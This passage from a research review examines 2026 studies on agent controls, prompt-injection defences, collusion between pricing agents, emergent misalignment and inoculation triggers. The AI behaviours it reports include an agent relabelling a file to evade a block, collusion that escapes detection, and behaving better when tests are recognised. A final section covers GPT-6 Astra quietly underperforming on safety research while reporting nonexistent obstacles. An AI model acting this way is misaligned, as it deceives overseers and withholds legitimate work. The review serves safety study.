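A second language model might notice such a mistake, but it would have to read the request and the proposed action and then generate a verdict token by token. Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC*, a proposed design for controls on agents, that a check should never take as long as a call to the main model. Checking a spending limit or a list of approved recipients takes from microseconds to a few milliseconds, whereas another model call roughly doubles the time for each step. In the Greek system, a second call as long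 as the first would raise the average request from 2.1 to 4.0 seconds. The second model would also reintroduce some of the unpredictability that the check is meant to limit. Besanson reports no measurements, and a smaller model would take less time, but the argument explains why the two kinds of check differ so much in speed.

The overhead is lower if the system calls a model once per task instead of once per step. In *TraceGrant*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists what the agent may do. Fixed rules then check each action against the contract, and further checks confirm that the action happened as authorised.

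On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the average time per task rose from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds, a factor of 1.32, and token use rose by a factor of 1.37. The system made one additional model call per task, which raised the number of calls by about 17 per cent. The rest of the increase in tokens came from longer calls, which had to include the contract and a record of the agent's progress. On a second benchmark with shorter tasks, time rose by a factor of 1.41 and token use by a factor of 1.25.

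TraceGrant reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 9.6 per cent to zero. Of 100 attacks that Liao and colleagues designed specifically against TraceGrant, two succeeded, both by changing payment details in a document that the user had told the agent to read. Whether this protection is worth the overhead depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, the system has to process about 10,400 tasks for each attack it prevents, which adds about 157 million tokens and 21 hours of waiting in total. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the computing costs $157 per prevented attack, which is a low price for protecting a bank account but a high one for protecting a list of restaurant bookings.

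### Calling a model only for doubtful cases

Most actions are easy to judge, so a system can save the expensive check for the rest. If the fixed rules take 12 milliseconds and a model's verdict takes 2 seconds, the average delay per action is:

Delay = 12 + (share of actions sent to the model) × 2,000 milliseconds

Sending every action to the model adds an average of 2,012 milliseconds per action. Sending one in 10 adds 212, and sending one in 50 adds 52. The model check still delays doubtful actions by the full two seconds but hardly slows routine ones.

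*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind. A classifier compares the agent's sequence of actions, and the source of each value it uses, with records of earlier legitimate runs. It allows or blocks the clear cases. For the others, a second check looks up sensitive values, such as a recipient's address, in a list of known values and confirms that they came from a trusted source. A language model judges only the cases that are still unresolved, by comparing the action with the user's request. The system blocked 94.3 per cent of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let through about 95 per cent of legitimate runs. The paper reports that it causes less delay than four defences that rely more on language models.

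Some of the overhead remains even on routine actions, because every time the agent uses a tool, it has to write extra text to report where each value came from. An unfamiliar but legitimate job is also more likely to look doubtful, so a team whose work changes often would save less.

The cheap checks also limit how much the model can protect. If they wrongly clear 4 per cent of harmful actions, those actions never reach the model, so even a perfect one would miss them. Stricter settings would send it more harmful actions, but also more harmless ones, and would cost more. An attacker who learns what the classifier treats as routine has a reason to make the next attack look routine.

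## Simulated groups of agents under rules and sanctions

Agent-Sentry and TraceGrant check the actions of a single agent, but some failures require at least two agents. For example, if two shops' pricing agents each keep prices high as long as the other does, customers pay too much even though neither agent has taken a forbidden action. Researchers have tested rules against such failures in small artificial markets and communities. In one market, monitored rules with fines cut severe collusion by nearly 90%. In a simulated community, safety instructions seemed to make some groups worse.

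### Two firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two firms and two products. A language model runs each firm and decides every round how much of each product to make. The more the firms make of a product, the lower its price. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. In an earlier version of the game, by Lin and colleagues (2024), one firm made product A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents soon divided the market, each making almost only the product that cost it less, although nobody had told them to.

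The 2026 experiment measures collusion by how far each firm concentrates on one product and how much of each product comes from a single firm. It compares both figures with a competitive benchmark, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. With Lin and colleagues' costs and demand, a firm at the benchmark devotes 64 per cent of its output to the product it makes more cheaply. A run counts as severe collusion if that share exceeds about 84 per cent.

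The researchers compared three regimes:

- Without rules, each agent simply tries to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- Under a written prohibition, the prompt also forbids collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warns that someone may be watching.
- Under enforcement, software looks for signs of collusion and issues a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms can regain good standing through a few rounds of acceptable conduct.

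Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs without rules, 40 of 90 with the written prohibition and 5 of 90 with enforcement. The small drop under the prohibition could easily be due to chance, but the drop under enforcement is unlikely to be. Enforcement also reduced the average level of collusion in all six model pairings tested. The prohibition reduced it in some pairings but made GPT-5 Mini's firms collude more.

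This is good evidence that the enforcement package as a whole reduced market division, but weaker evidence that the fines did, because the software also sent every firm a notice each round, which told firms in trouble to "diversify across commodities". A fourth regime with these notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The researchers had also chosen the penalties after trial runs, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe division, but they describe no similar search for a better-worded prohibition.

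### Collusion that the measure would miss

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report neither prices nor an estimate of what customers gained. In Lin and colleagues' game, a product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for each unit on sale. The table applies this formula to four patterns of output to show why the omission matters.

| Pattern | Each firm's output, cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm per round | Collusion rating |
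|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | None |
| Complete division | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | Severe |
| Lopsided, high output | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | Severe |
| Benchmark proportions, lower output | 38.2 and 21.8 | $70.00 | $1,582 | None |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near the third pattern, which counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than at the competitive benchmark. In the last pattern, the firms charge the same price as under complete division, but the measure shows no collusion because it does not account for total output. If enforcement moved firms from the third pattern to the last, the collusion rating would drop from severe to none while prices rose by 22 per cent.

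The two firms' combined profit was 16 per cent lower with enforcement than without rules. That might mean lower prices, but the researchers attribute the fall partly to the fines themselves and don't report how much the fines took, so it's unclear whether prices fell. Firms that diversify also make more of the product their rival could make for $10 less, which wastes money.

Dividing the market completely earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35 per cent fine would cost it $630, so division becomes unprofitable once the firm expects a fine in more than 56 per cent of rounds. The software's main signals are the same two concentration measures that define the outcome. It also checks for firms that change output together or make nearly equal amounts. Two firms that cut output gradually and kept their old proportions could avoid all four signals, and even a 100 per cent fine would then have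 no effect on them.

The software issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The researchers set its thresholds to avoid false positives, but they don't report how many of the penalised firms were coordinating and how many were independently making what they made most cheaply. Pairing an agent with a simple program that cannot collude would help test this, because any fine in those runs would be a false positive. The software calls no language model, so it should cost little to run, although the paper gives no figure.

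### An experiment that recorded prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) directly measured the prices that two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set over 300 rounds. On the collusion index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. The table covers the version of the prompt that led to high prices, with seven runs per regime.

| Regime | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
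|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. Customers paid about 13 per cent less than they did without a regulator, and the firms lost about 5 per cent of their profits to penalties. The lower price is better evidence of a real benefit than a fall in market division, because high prices hurt customers directly. With seven runs each, though, the difference between the effects of the warning and the penalty is uncertain. The regulator also knew the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real one would have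 to estimate.

The third seller had the largest effect. It pushed prices below the competitive level for a market that includes such a seller. Garra warns that this may be too much pressure. A real firm might leave the market, which the simulated firms could not do.

### A written rule that worked, at a price

The written prohibition failed in the first market, but written rules may still bind agents in other settings. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave an agent a confidential file and a choice between a specialist at its own company and one at another company. The file was allowed to go to the other company only with approval or after authorised removal of the sensitive content. Sending the file out earned 10 points, asking for approval first earned 9, and using the internal specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the run.

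| Regime, 384 runs each | Violations | Tasks completed within the rules | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 | 7.51 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 | 7.37 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 | 6.24 |
| Software that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 | 7.08 |
| Software that checks the file's original restrictions | 0 | 367 | 6.78 |

The detailed rule eliminated violations and raised the number of completed tasks, but the work was worth 17 per cent less. The loss seems to come from the rule's wording, which required agents to use the internal specialist if one was available and to request approval only if the task required outside help. The average score of 6.24 nearly matches the internal route's average value of 6.25, so agents probably took that route even when it was worth 2 and approval would have brought 9. A better rule would have required them to request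 approval whenever the outside specialist was much better. The points come from X's own scale, so the size of the loss means little outside the experiment.

With the software that checked labels, some failures moved elsewhere within the same task. The software blocked a forbidden transfer in 32 runs, but in eight of those the agent still got the file out later. In one recorded run, the agent recognised that the rules blocked the outside route, relabelled the file, which made the transfer look permitted, and sent it. Nobody had told the agents to look for a loophole, but X had built this weakness in deliberately, so the rate is no guide to ordinary systems. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, also caused 18 of the 22 violations.

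X also found that announcing a limit led agents to sometimes request the full amount when they needed less. Four agents shared a pool of computing power, and software capped each request at 30 units. When agents needed less than 30, they requested exactly 30 in 2 of 512 cases if the cap was secret, and in 23 of 512 if they knew it. Adding a sentence that asked them to request only what they needed reduced the number of these requests to zero.

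A written rule may have worked better in the file experiment than in the market experiment because it covered a single action and left the agent an acceptable way to finish. In the market, the prohibition competed with an instruction to maximise profit, and collusion built up over many rounds. The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Safety instructions in a coercive group

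In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) argues that safety instructions can move harm out of sight. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares this to offenders who learn to express remorse in therapy but don't change their behaviour. He also cites Wilde's theory that people take more risks when they feel safer. His evidence comes from 1,584 simulated conversations in 16 languages.

Each conversation places ten characters, all played by the same language model, in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, a fixed script introduces sexual themes, coerced intimacy, punishment of those who resist and enforced silence. Some, all or none of the characters receive an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harm and to protect the vulnerable. Software then counts three things in what they say: private thoughts, which it recognises by brackets or asterisks;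 sexual words; and protective words. Fukui combines them into two indices, with each count measured in standard deviations from its average:

Group pathology = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Dissociation = private thoughts + protective speech − sexual content

With the model Llama 3.3 70B, group pathology was 1.8 standard deviations lower in English when all ten characters had the instruction than when none did, but 0.8 standard deviations higher in Japanese. Dissociation rose with the share of instructed characters in all of the 16 languages except German. Fukui concludes that the instruction improves what evaluators can see while deepening a hidden conflict between what agents say and what they do.

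### Why the indices can't show hidden harm

If the instruction worked exactly as intended, protective speech might rise by one standard deviation and sexual content fall by one, while private thoughts stayed the same. The group pathology index would then fall by 2 and the dissociation index would rise by 2. Fukui treats that combination as a sign that harm has moved out of sight, so a complete success would look like displacement.

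Adding the two indices cancels everything except private thoughts, which count twice. Private thoughts are therefore the only independent evidence of hidden conflict. Fukui found that they did not increase in the eight languages, including English, where group pathology fell. Dissociation rose there because the agents produced more protective speech, less sexual content or both, as instructed.

Private thoughts increased in the other eight languages, and this accounts for the whole difference between the two groups. But text in brackets may be a stage direction, a moral objection or a sign of distress. In the Japanese conversations where every character had the instruction, 93 of the 134 private thoughts came in the turn that introduced sexual themes. Reacting to that with an unspoken thought is not obviously harmful.

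The simulation also can't show whether the characters' conduct matches their speech. The script continues in the same way whatever they say, so neither a refusal nor a harmful remark changes what happens to anyone. Testing Fukui's claim would require characters whose choices affect what happens to the others, and a count of how many are harmed.

Fukui's most persuasive example of compliance without substance involves Japanese-speaking characters, who often made vague appeals to harmony. When he told them to address individuals by name, they used more names, but some just added a name to the same kind of appeal, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". Such remarks made up 2.2 per cent of protective speech, compared with 0.8 per cent without the instruction. This shows that agents can follow an instruction's wording and miss its purpose, but these cases were too rare to explain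 a general rise in harm.

### How strong is the Japanese result?

The Japanese increase comes from 15 conversations with the instruction and 15 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. Fukui had not predicted the increase or registered the analysis in advance, and his pilot had suggested four other hypotheses, none of which was supported. The 16-language study, which also used Llama, again found an increase in Japanese, so the increase may be a real feature of Llama.

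Even so, it may not be an increase in harm. When the script required silence, 74 per cent of Japanese-speaking characters refused if all of them had the instruction, compared with 52 per cent if none did. Fukui fairly objects that these refusals were vague and collective, but more characters did resist.

Two other models did not reproduce the reversal. Group pathology in Japanese fell by 0.5 standard deviations with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.1 with Qwen3-Next, though chance could explain either change. In English, it fell with all three models, clearly so with Llama and GPT-4o-mini. However, the instruction did not produce the planned increase in protective speech in either additional model. They may not have followed all of it, so their results don't rule out a reversal in models that do.

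GPT-4o-mini produced so few private thoughts that the dissociation index was unusable. Fukui suggests that this model has closed the channel that would show its conflict. On that reading, both many private thoughts and almost none are evidence of hidden conflict, so no result could count against the theory.

Fukui also acknowledges a simpler explanation for the differences between languages. The safety instruction was always in English, so most groups received an order in one language and spoke another. He didn't test the same instruction in Japanese, and no native speakers checked the translated scripts. His advice to test safety instructions in every language people will use them in is sensible whether or not the theory of hidden harm is correct.

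### Full records of an artificial world

A simulation can record every action, including those that a control blocks, so X could distinguish agents that never tried to break the rule from agents that tried and failed. A count of violations would not show this difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' software logged every quantity and price, so someone could still use those records to work out whether customers paid less, with far less effort than a new experiment would take.

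A simulated fine is only a number in a prompt, so it can't bankrupt a company or put anyone out of work. The simulated firms couldn't hire lawyers to fight a fine, as a real firm could. They also couldn't merge, move to an unregulated market or send each other secret messages. A real firm might do any of these after a regulator blocked its first choice, so the experiment can't show how often failures would move elsewhere.

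In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents that contribute to a common fund choose each round between a group whose members can punish one another and a group without punishment. According to *PAVE* (2026), a later paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, agents built on reasoning models systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. A trial that placed every agent in the group with punishment would not have shown that the reasoning models avoid it when they have the choice.

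The results also depend on how harsh the simulation is. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that share a fishery write their own binding rules, which can include fines and expulsion. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive. Under that scarcity, agents sacrificed their peers and themselves, and how readily they did so depended partly on one sentence in the prompt.

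## Training experiments where misbehaviour leaves one test and appears in another

Unlike prompts, monitors and fines, safety training changes the model itself. A developer therefore has to find out whether the model has stopped misbehaving in general or only on the kinds of questions in the test. In several recent experiments, a model passed the usual test but misbehaved when researchers changed a detail such as the format of the answer. It usually still misbehaved less than it would have without safety training, but some safety training caused failures that did not occur without it.

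### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that its answers resemble them. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model then told a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

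In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies, mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers per question. They then asked the same questions with a cue from the bad training data. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only with the cue.

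Their simplest case uses recipes in which every fish dish contains a poison and every other dish is safe. After training on a mix with 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip". With "fishing trip" in place of "road trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only a tenth of the recipes were poisonous.

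### Mixing in good data, or adding it afterwards

The recipes illustrate the first remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues also tried it by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. As a cue, they told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
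|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

When good conversations made up 10 per cent of the training data, the misbehaviour disappeared from the standard test. Raising that share to 80 per cent made little difference to GPT-4o's answers under the coding-style prompt. A developer who ran only the standard test would have seen no reason to go above 10 per cent.

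Dubiński and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts that resemble them. Adding good conversations to the training data discourages the first solution, because a model that is bad everywhere gets them wrong. But a model that misbehaves only around code can fit both the good conversations and the bad examples. Its misbehaviour in that context is still broad, and under a coding-style prompt it gives bad advice about marriage or money as well as writing bad code.

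The second remedy is to train on good data after the bad. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41 per cent under the coding-style prompt. The second rate is about ten times the first but still very small, at about ten answers in 2,400. The remaining misalignment is probably real, since the researchers found the same pattern with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a different set of good conversations.

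### How much the remedies removed

Neither result is displacement. The untreated model, trained only on insecure code, also misbehaved more around code. In the original experiment with GPT-4o, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on ordinary questions and 65 per cent when the prompts had coding cues. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training mix, the rate on ordinary questions fell by at least 98 per cent, to under 0.4 per cent, and the rate with coding cues fell by about 66 per cent, to 22.3 per cent.

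Developers can use those figures to estimate how much the remedy would help in use. If one question in ten comes with coding cues, the untreated model gives misaligned answers about 24.5 per cent of the time and the treated model about 2.6 per cent. In a programming tool, where almost every question has such cues, the rates are closer to 65 and 22 per cent. These estimates are rough because the 65 per cent comes from an earlier experiment with differently worded cues, but the remedy still has a real benefit, which the standard test overstated.

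Misbehaviour that the standard test misses matters because a developer may become less careful once the results look clean. A developer who would never release a model that gave 20 per cent misaligned answers might put it into a programming tool if the test showed only 0.4 per cent. Users of that tool could then be worse off than if the remedy had visibly failed. The harm would come from the developer's decision, much as a driver may take more risks in a safer car. None of these experiments measured that harm.

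### An inoculation that created a new trigger

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an explanation to them. For example, a developer might put a sentence before every piece of insecure code stating that the user wants insecure code. The model is then less likely to learn to do harm unasked. The sentence is left out when people use the model, and ideally the model then doesn't write insecure code unless asked.

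An early, related method used coding requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson. GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests appeared aligned on standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside a similar classroom request, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3 per cent.

They then trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". (A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation.) The resulting models gave misaligned answers even under innocent system prompts, including one that called the model "maximally truth-seeking". Ordinary GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code did not. But the comparison didn't include models trained on insecure code without the inoculation, so it can't show whether inoculation increased misalignment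 under these prompts or just failed to prevent it.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues includes the missing comparison. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions specified an unusual format for the answer. For some models, they added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. They then asked every model its name, again specifying the unusual format, and counted how often it answered "Hitler".

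| System prompt during the test | Models without inoculation | Inoculated models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1% or less in seven of ten models |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to about 90%, depending on the model |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

The bottom row shows displacement, because the failure rate was nearly 100 per cent in the treated model and zero in the untreated model under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues compare the near-100 per cent with the 31 per cent in the top row, but those two results differ in prompt as well as training. Comparing results under the same prompt makes their case stronger.

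Whether the inoculation is still worthwhile depends on how often the trigger comes up. Suppose that every conversation in the unusual format has either no system prompt or the exact inoculation prompt. For every 100 conversations of each kind, the inoculation prevents 31 failures where there is no system prompt and causes 100 where the inoculation prompt is present. Total failures therefore fall as long as the inoculation prompt appears in fewer than about 24 per cent of conversations in that format, and an exact match should be much rarer than that. Less predictable triggers are more worrying, because some inoculated models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

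The evidence of displacement also covers only the persona. On the eight standard questions, inoculation lowered misaligned answers from 11 to 6 per cent, and the inoculation prompt brought them back up to 13. Models without inoculation ranged from 3 to 19 per cent depending on the system prompt, so 13 per cent is not unusual. With a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, a narrower range of prompts also triggered the persona. The exact wording still produced "Hitler" 90 per cent of the time, and some paraphrases brought the persona back too, but the same sentence without "well-known" did not.

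These experiments used examples that other models or people had written. Commercial training more often rewards a model's own attempts, which Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate. They trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, to give wrong answers to trivia questions. After training on its own wrong answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of the standard questions, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced this rate to 3.1 per cent, from 18.4 per cent in a similar experiment without it. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help.

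### Chat tests and agent tests

Whether a model behaves well can depend on something much broader than a phrase in its prompt, such as whether it is chatting or working as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of their training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

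The removal was again incomplete, and the misbehaviour showed no sign of rising on the agent tests. Developers could anticipate this gap more easily than a reaction to the word "fishing", because they knew that people would use the model as an agent. Inoculation prompting did better in the same study, cutting the misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't rule out the kind of trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found.

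A later experiment at Anthropic shows that a model can learn to misbehave in some settings but not others without any corrective training. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but, like the regular model, refused to help with a terrorist plot. It helped with such requests only when the prompt said the response would be graded and a grader was visible in the environment. A safety test that looks like an exam would therefore exaggerate how dangerous this model is to an ordinary user.

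A test can also understate misbehaviour if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Apollo Research studied training meant to stop OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from acting covertly. The training reduced covert actions, though rare serious cases remained. It also raised the share of samples in which the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Apollo Research accepts that some of the improvement may come from this awareness. If so, that part would disappear in real work, and the published failure rate would be too low.

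### The same training in three settings

Matched prompts show how a finished model reacts to different contexts, but context also matters while a model is still learning. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from the satisfaction scores of simulated users. Half of the users gave high scores to advice that pleased them immediately but would hurt them later. One of these users, an aspiring fashion model, wanted to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. The chat models could also earn points safely, for instance by asking such a user sympathetic questions.

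Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful the answers to these users were than answers to everyone else. A correlation of −1 in the table means larger models always behaved better, and +1 means they always behaved worse.

| Setting | How the model recognises a susceptible user | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | A description in the prompt | −0.84 |
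| General advice | The user's writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The user's writing style | +0.72 |

To find out why the sign of the correlation changed, the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy setting one step at a time. Once they told the model it was a therapist, the larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing and exploiting an unspoken wish for approval.

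The reversal in the table concerns model size, although the paper's title could suggest that safety training reduces harm in some settings and increases it in others. Eshuijs and colleagues tested safety training separately in the therapy setting, using two models of about 7 billion parameters that had never had any. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their own size showed little or no harm. This is fairly good evidence that safety training protected the models in that setting, but it is no evidence that safety training increases harm in the other two settings.

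A test before training would not have identified the risky models. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, started out treating the two groups of users alike. The two larger ones stayed fairly safe in the therapy setting, but the 4-billion-parameter model suddenly became more harmful halfway through training and ended up worse than the two smallest models. A developer who continues to train a model on customers' ratings would have to repeat the safety tests during training.

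### Calmer models that miss more errors

Some remedies damage a different ability. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied what happens when a user keeps rejecting a model's answers. The replies of their test model, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, became apologetic and despairing. The researchers call this frustration, without assuming that the model feels anything. After seven rejections, the model took 65 per cent of the opportunities they gave it to misbehave, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Most of the increase came from opening an answer key that it had been told not to read.

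Jhaveri and colleagues tried several kinds of fine-tuning to reduce the frustration. One trained the model towards a joyful character, and another used invented documents that present failure in a better light. The rest used the model's own correct solutions to arithmetic problems, rewritten in a calm or neutral tone, with or without "review" episodes in which the model finds and fixes a planted mistake. All the models then continued the same conversations, so that differences in their earlier replies could not affect the result. The researchers also gave the models reasoning with a wrong step, to see whether they would fix the error.

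| Fine-tuning | Change in misbehaviour after seven rejections | Change in wrong steps repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with review | −18.5 points | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
| Neutral solutions with review | −16.3 points | About the same |
| Calm solutions without review | −11.7 points | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| Joyful character | −29.2 points | −5.2 points |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 points | −22.7 points |

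The two remedies that reduced misbehaviour most also did the most damage to error correction. In a separate check, the joyful model caught 24.5 per cent of planted errors, against 40.5 per cent for the original. The model trained on documents about failure repaired far fewer wrong steps and marked 21 per cent of correct solutions as needing a fix, up from 10 per cent. Both remedies therefore moved failures from one test to another. In an assistant that checks invoices, missed errors could easily do more harm than occasionally looking at an answer key.

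The review episodes suggest a way round the problem. As in the multitask model, effort moved away from the part of the job that training ignored, and practice at finding mistakes seems to have protected that part. But the gentler remedies mostly reduced misbehaviour in general. Only the joyful character and the documents also reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, by 12.5 and 18.7 points. Whatever makes a model respond badly to failure may also help it notice failure. If so, a complete cure would always make the model somewhat worse at noticing failure. The study can't settle this, because it covers one model and the researchers trained each of the two harmful versions only once.

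A general ability test may not reveal that a repair has made a model refuse harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) examined repairs that change a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. For each dangerous request that a repair was supposed to block, the researchers wrote 19 harmful variations and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure. Some repairs made the model refuse many of the harmless requests, while its score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed.

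### Quiet underperformance on safety research

The researchers in these experiments set out to provoke misbehaviour, but OpenAI staff came across it in a model they were using for their own work. In August 2026, some of them noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

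OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, compared models on pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

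The researchers then removed certain runs to see what accounted for the gap.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| No open refusals | 5 points |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Astra's written reasoning seldom included a decision to do less, but passing ethical doubts were closely associated with worse work. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the worse work, since the tasks that prompt doubts may also be the ones where the safety wording makes the most difference for some other reason.

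It is unclear whether quiet underperformance replaced open refusal. If Astra would otherwise have refused, a visible failure has become a hidden one, and researchers may conclude that a method doesn't work when the model didn't try. Some evidence fits this idea. During Astra's reinforcement learning, in which graders score a model's attempts, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points. In some tests, one of those graders rated quiet withholding more favourably than an open refusal or the full work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the increase.

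In everyday use at OpenAI, however, Astra openly refused 1.63 per cent of safety requests and 0.56 per cent of capabilities requests. It stated in its reasoning that it would silently withhold help in 0.25 and 0.11 per cent, respectively. Both kinds of failure were more common on safety work, so one did not simply replace the other. If Sol, the earlier model, had often refused the safety versions, it would have completed fewer items there, but it didn't. Astra's quiet underperformance therefore seems mostly to have replaced finished work rather than refusals. To check this, OpenAI could count refusals, silent withholding and completed items on the same tasks at several points during training.

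OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation: training a model to avoid harmful requests also affects how it handles research that looks similar, such as building a deliberately misbehaving model to study it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes several researchers who agree, although one of them, Neel Nanda, objects that a well-behaved model would just say it didn't want to help. If this explanation is right, safety training has displaced a problem onto the people who do safety research. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately trying to obstruct them, but could not rule out motives that never appear in its reasoning.

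The best evidence for excessive caution is that the gap grew by half when the researchers added an instruction to be careful, which would take it from 6 points to about 9. The model was the same with and without the instruction, so a rule meant to prevent harm made this failure worse. This doesn't explain the original 6 points. The researchers also suspected one set of fine-tuning examples. When they subtracted its effect from the finished model's weights, the gap disappeared, but further experiments did not show that those examples alone could explain it.

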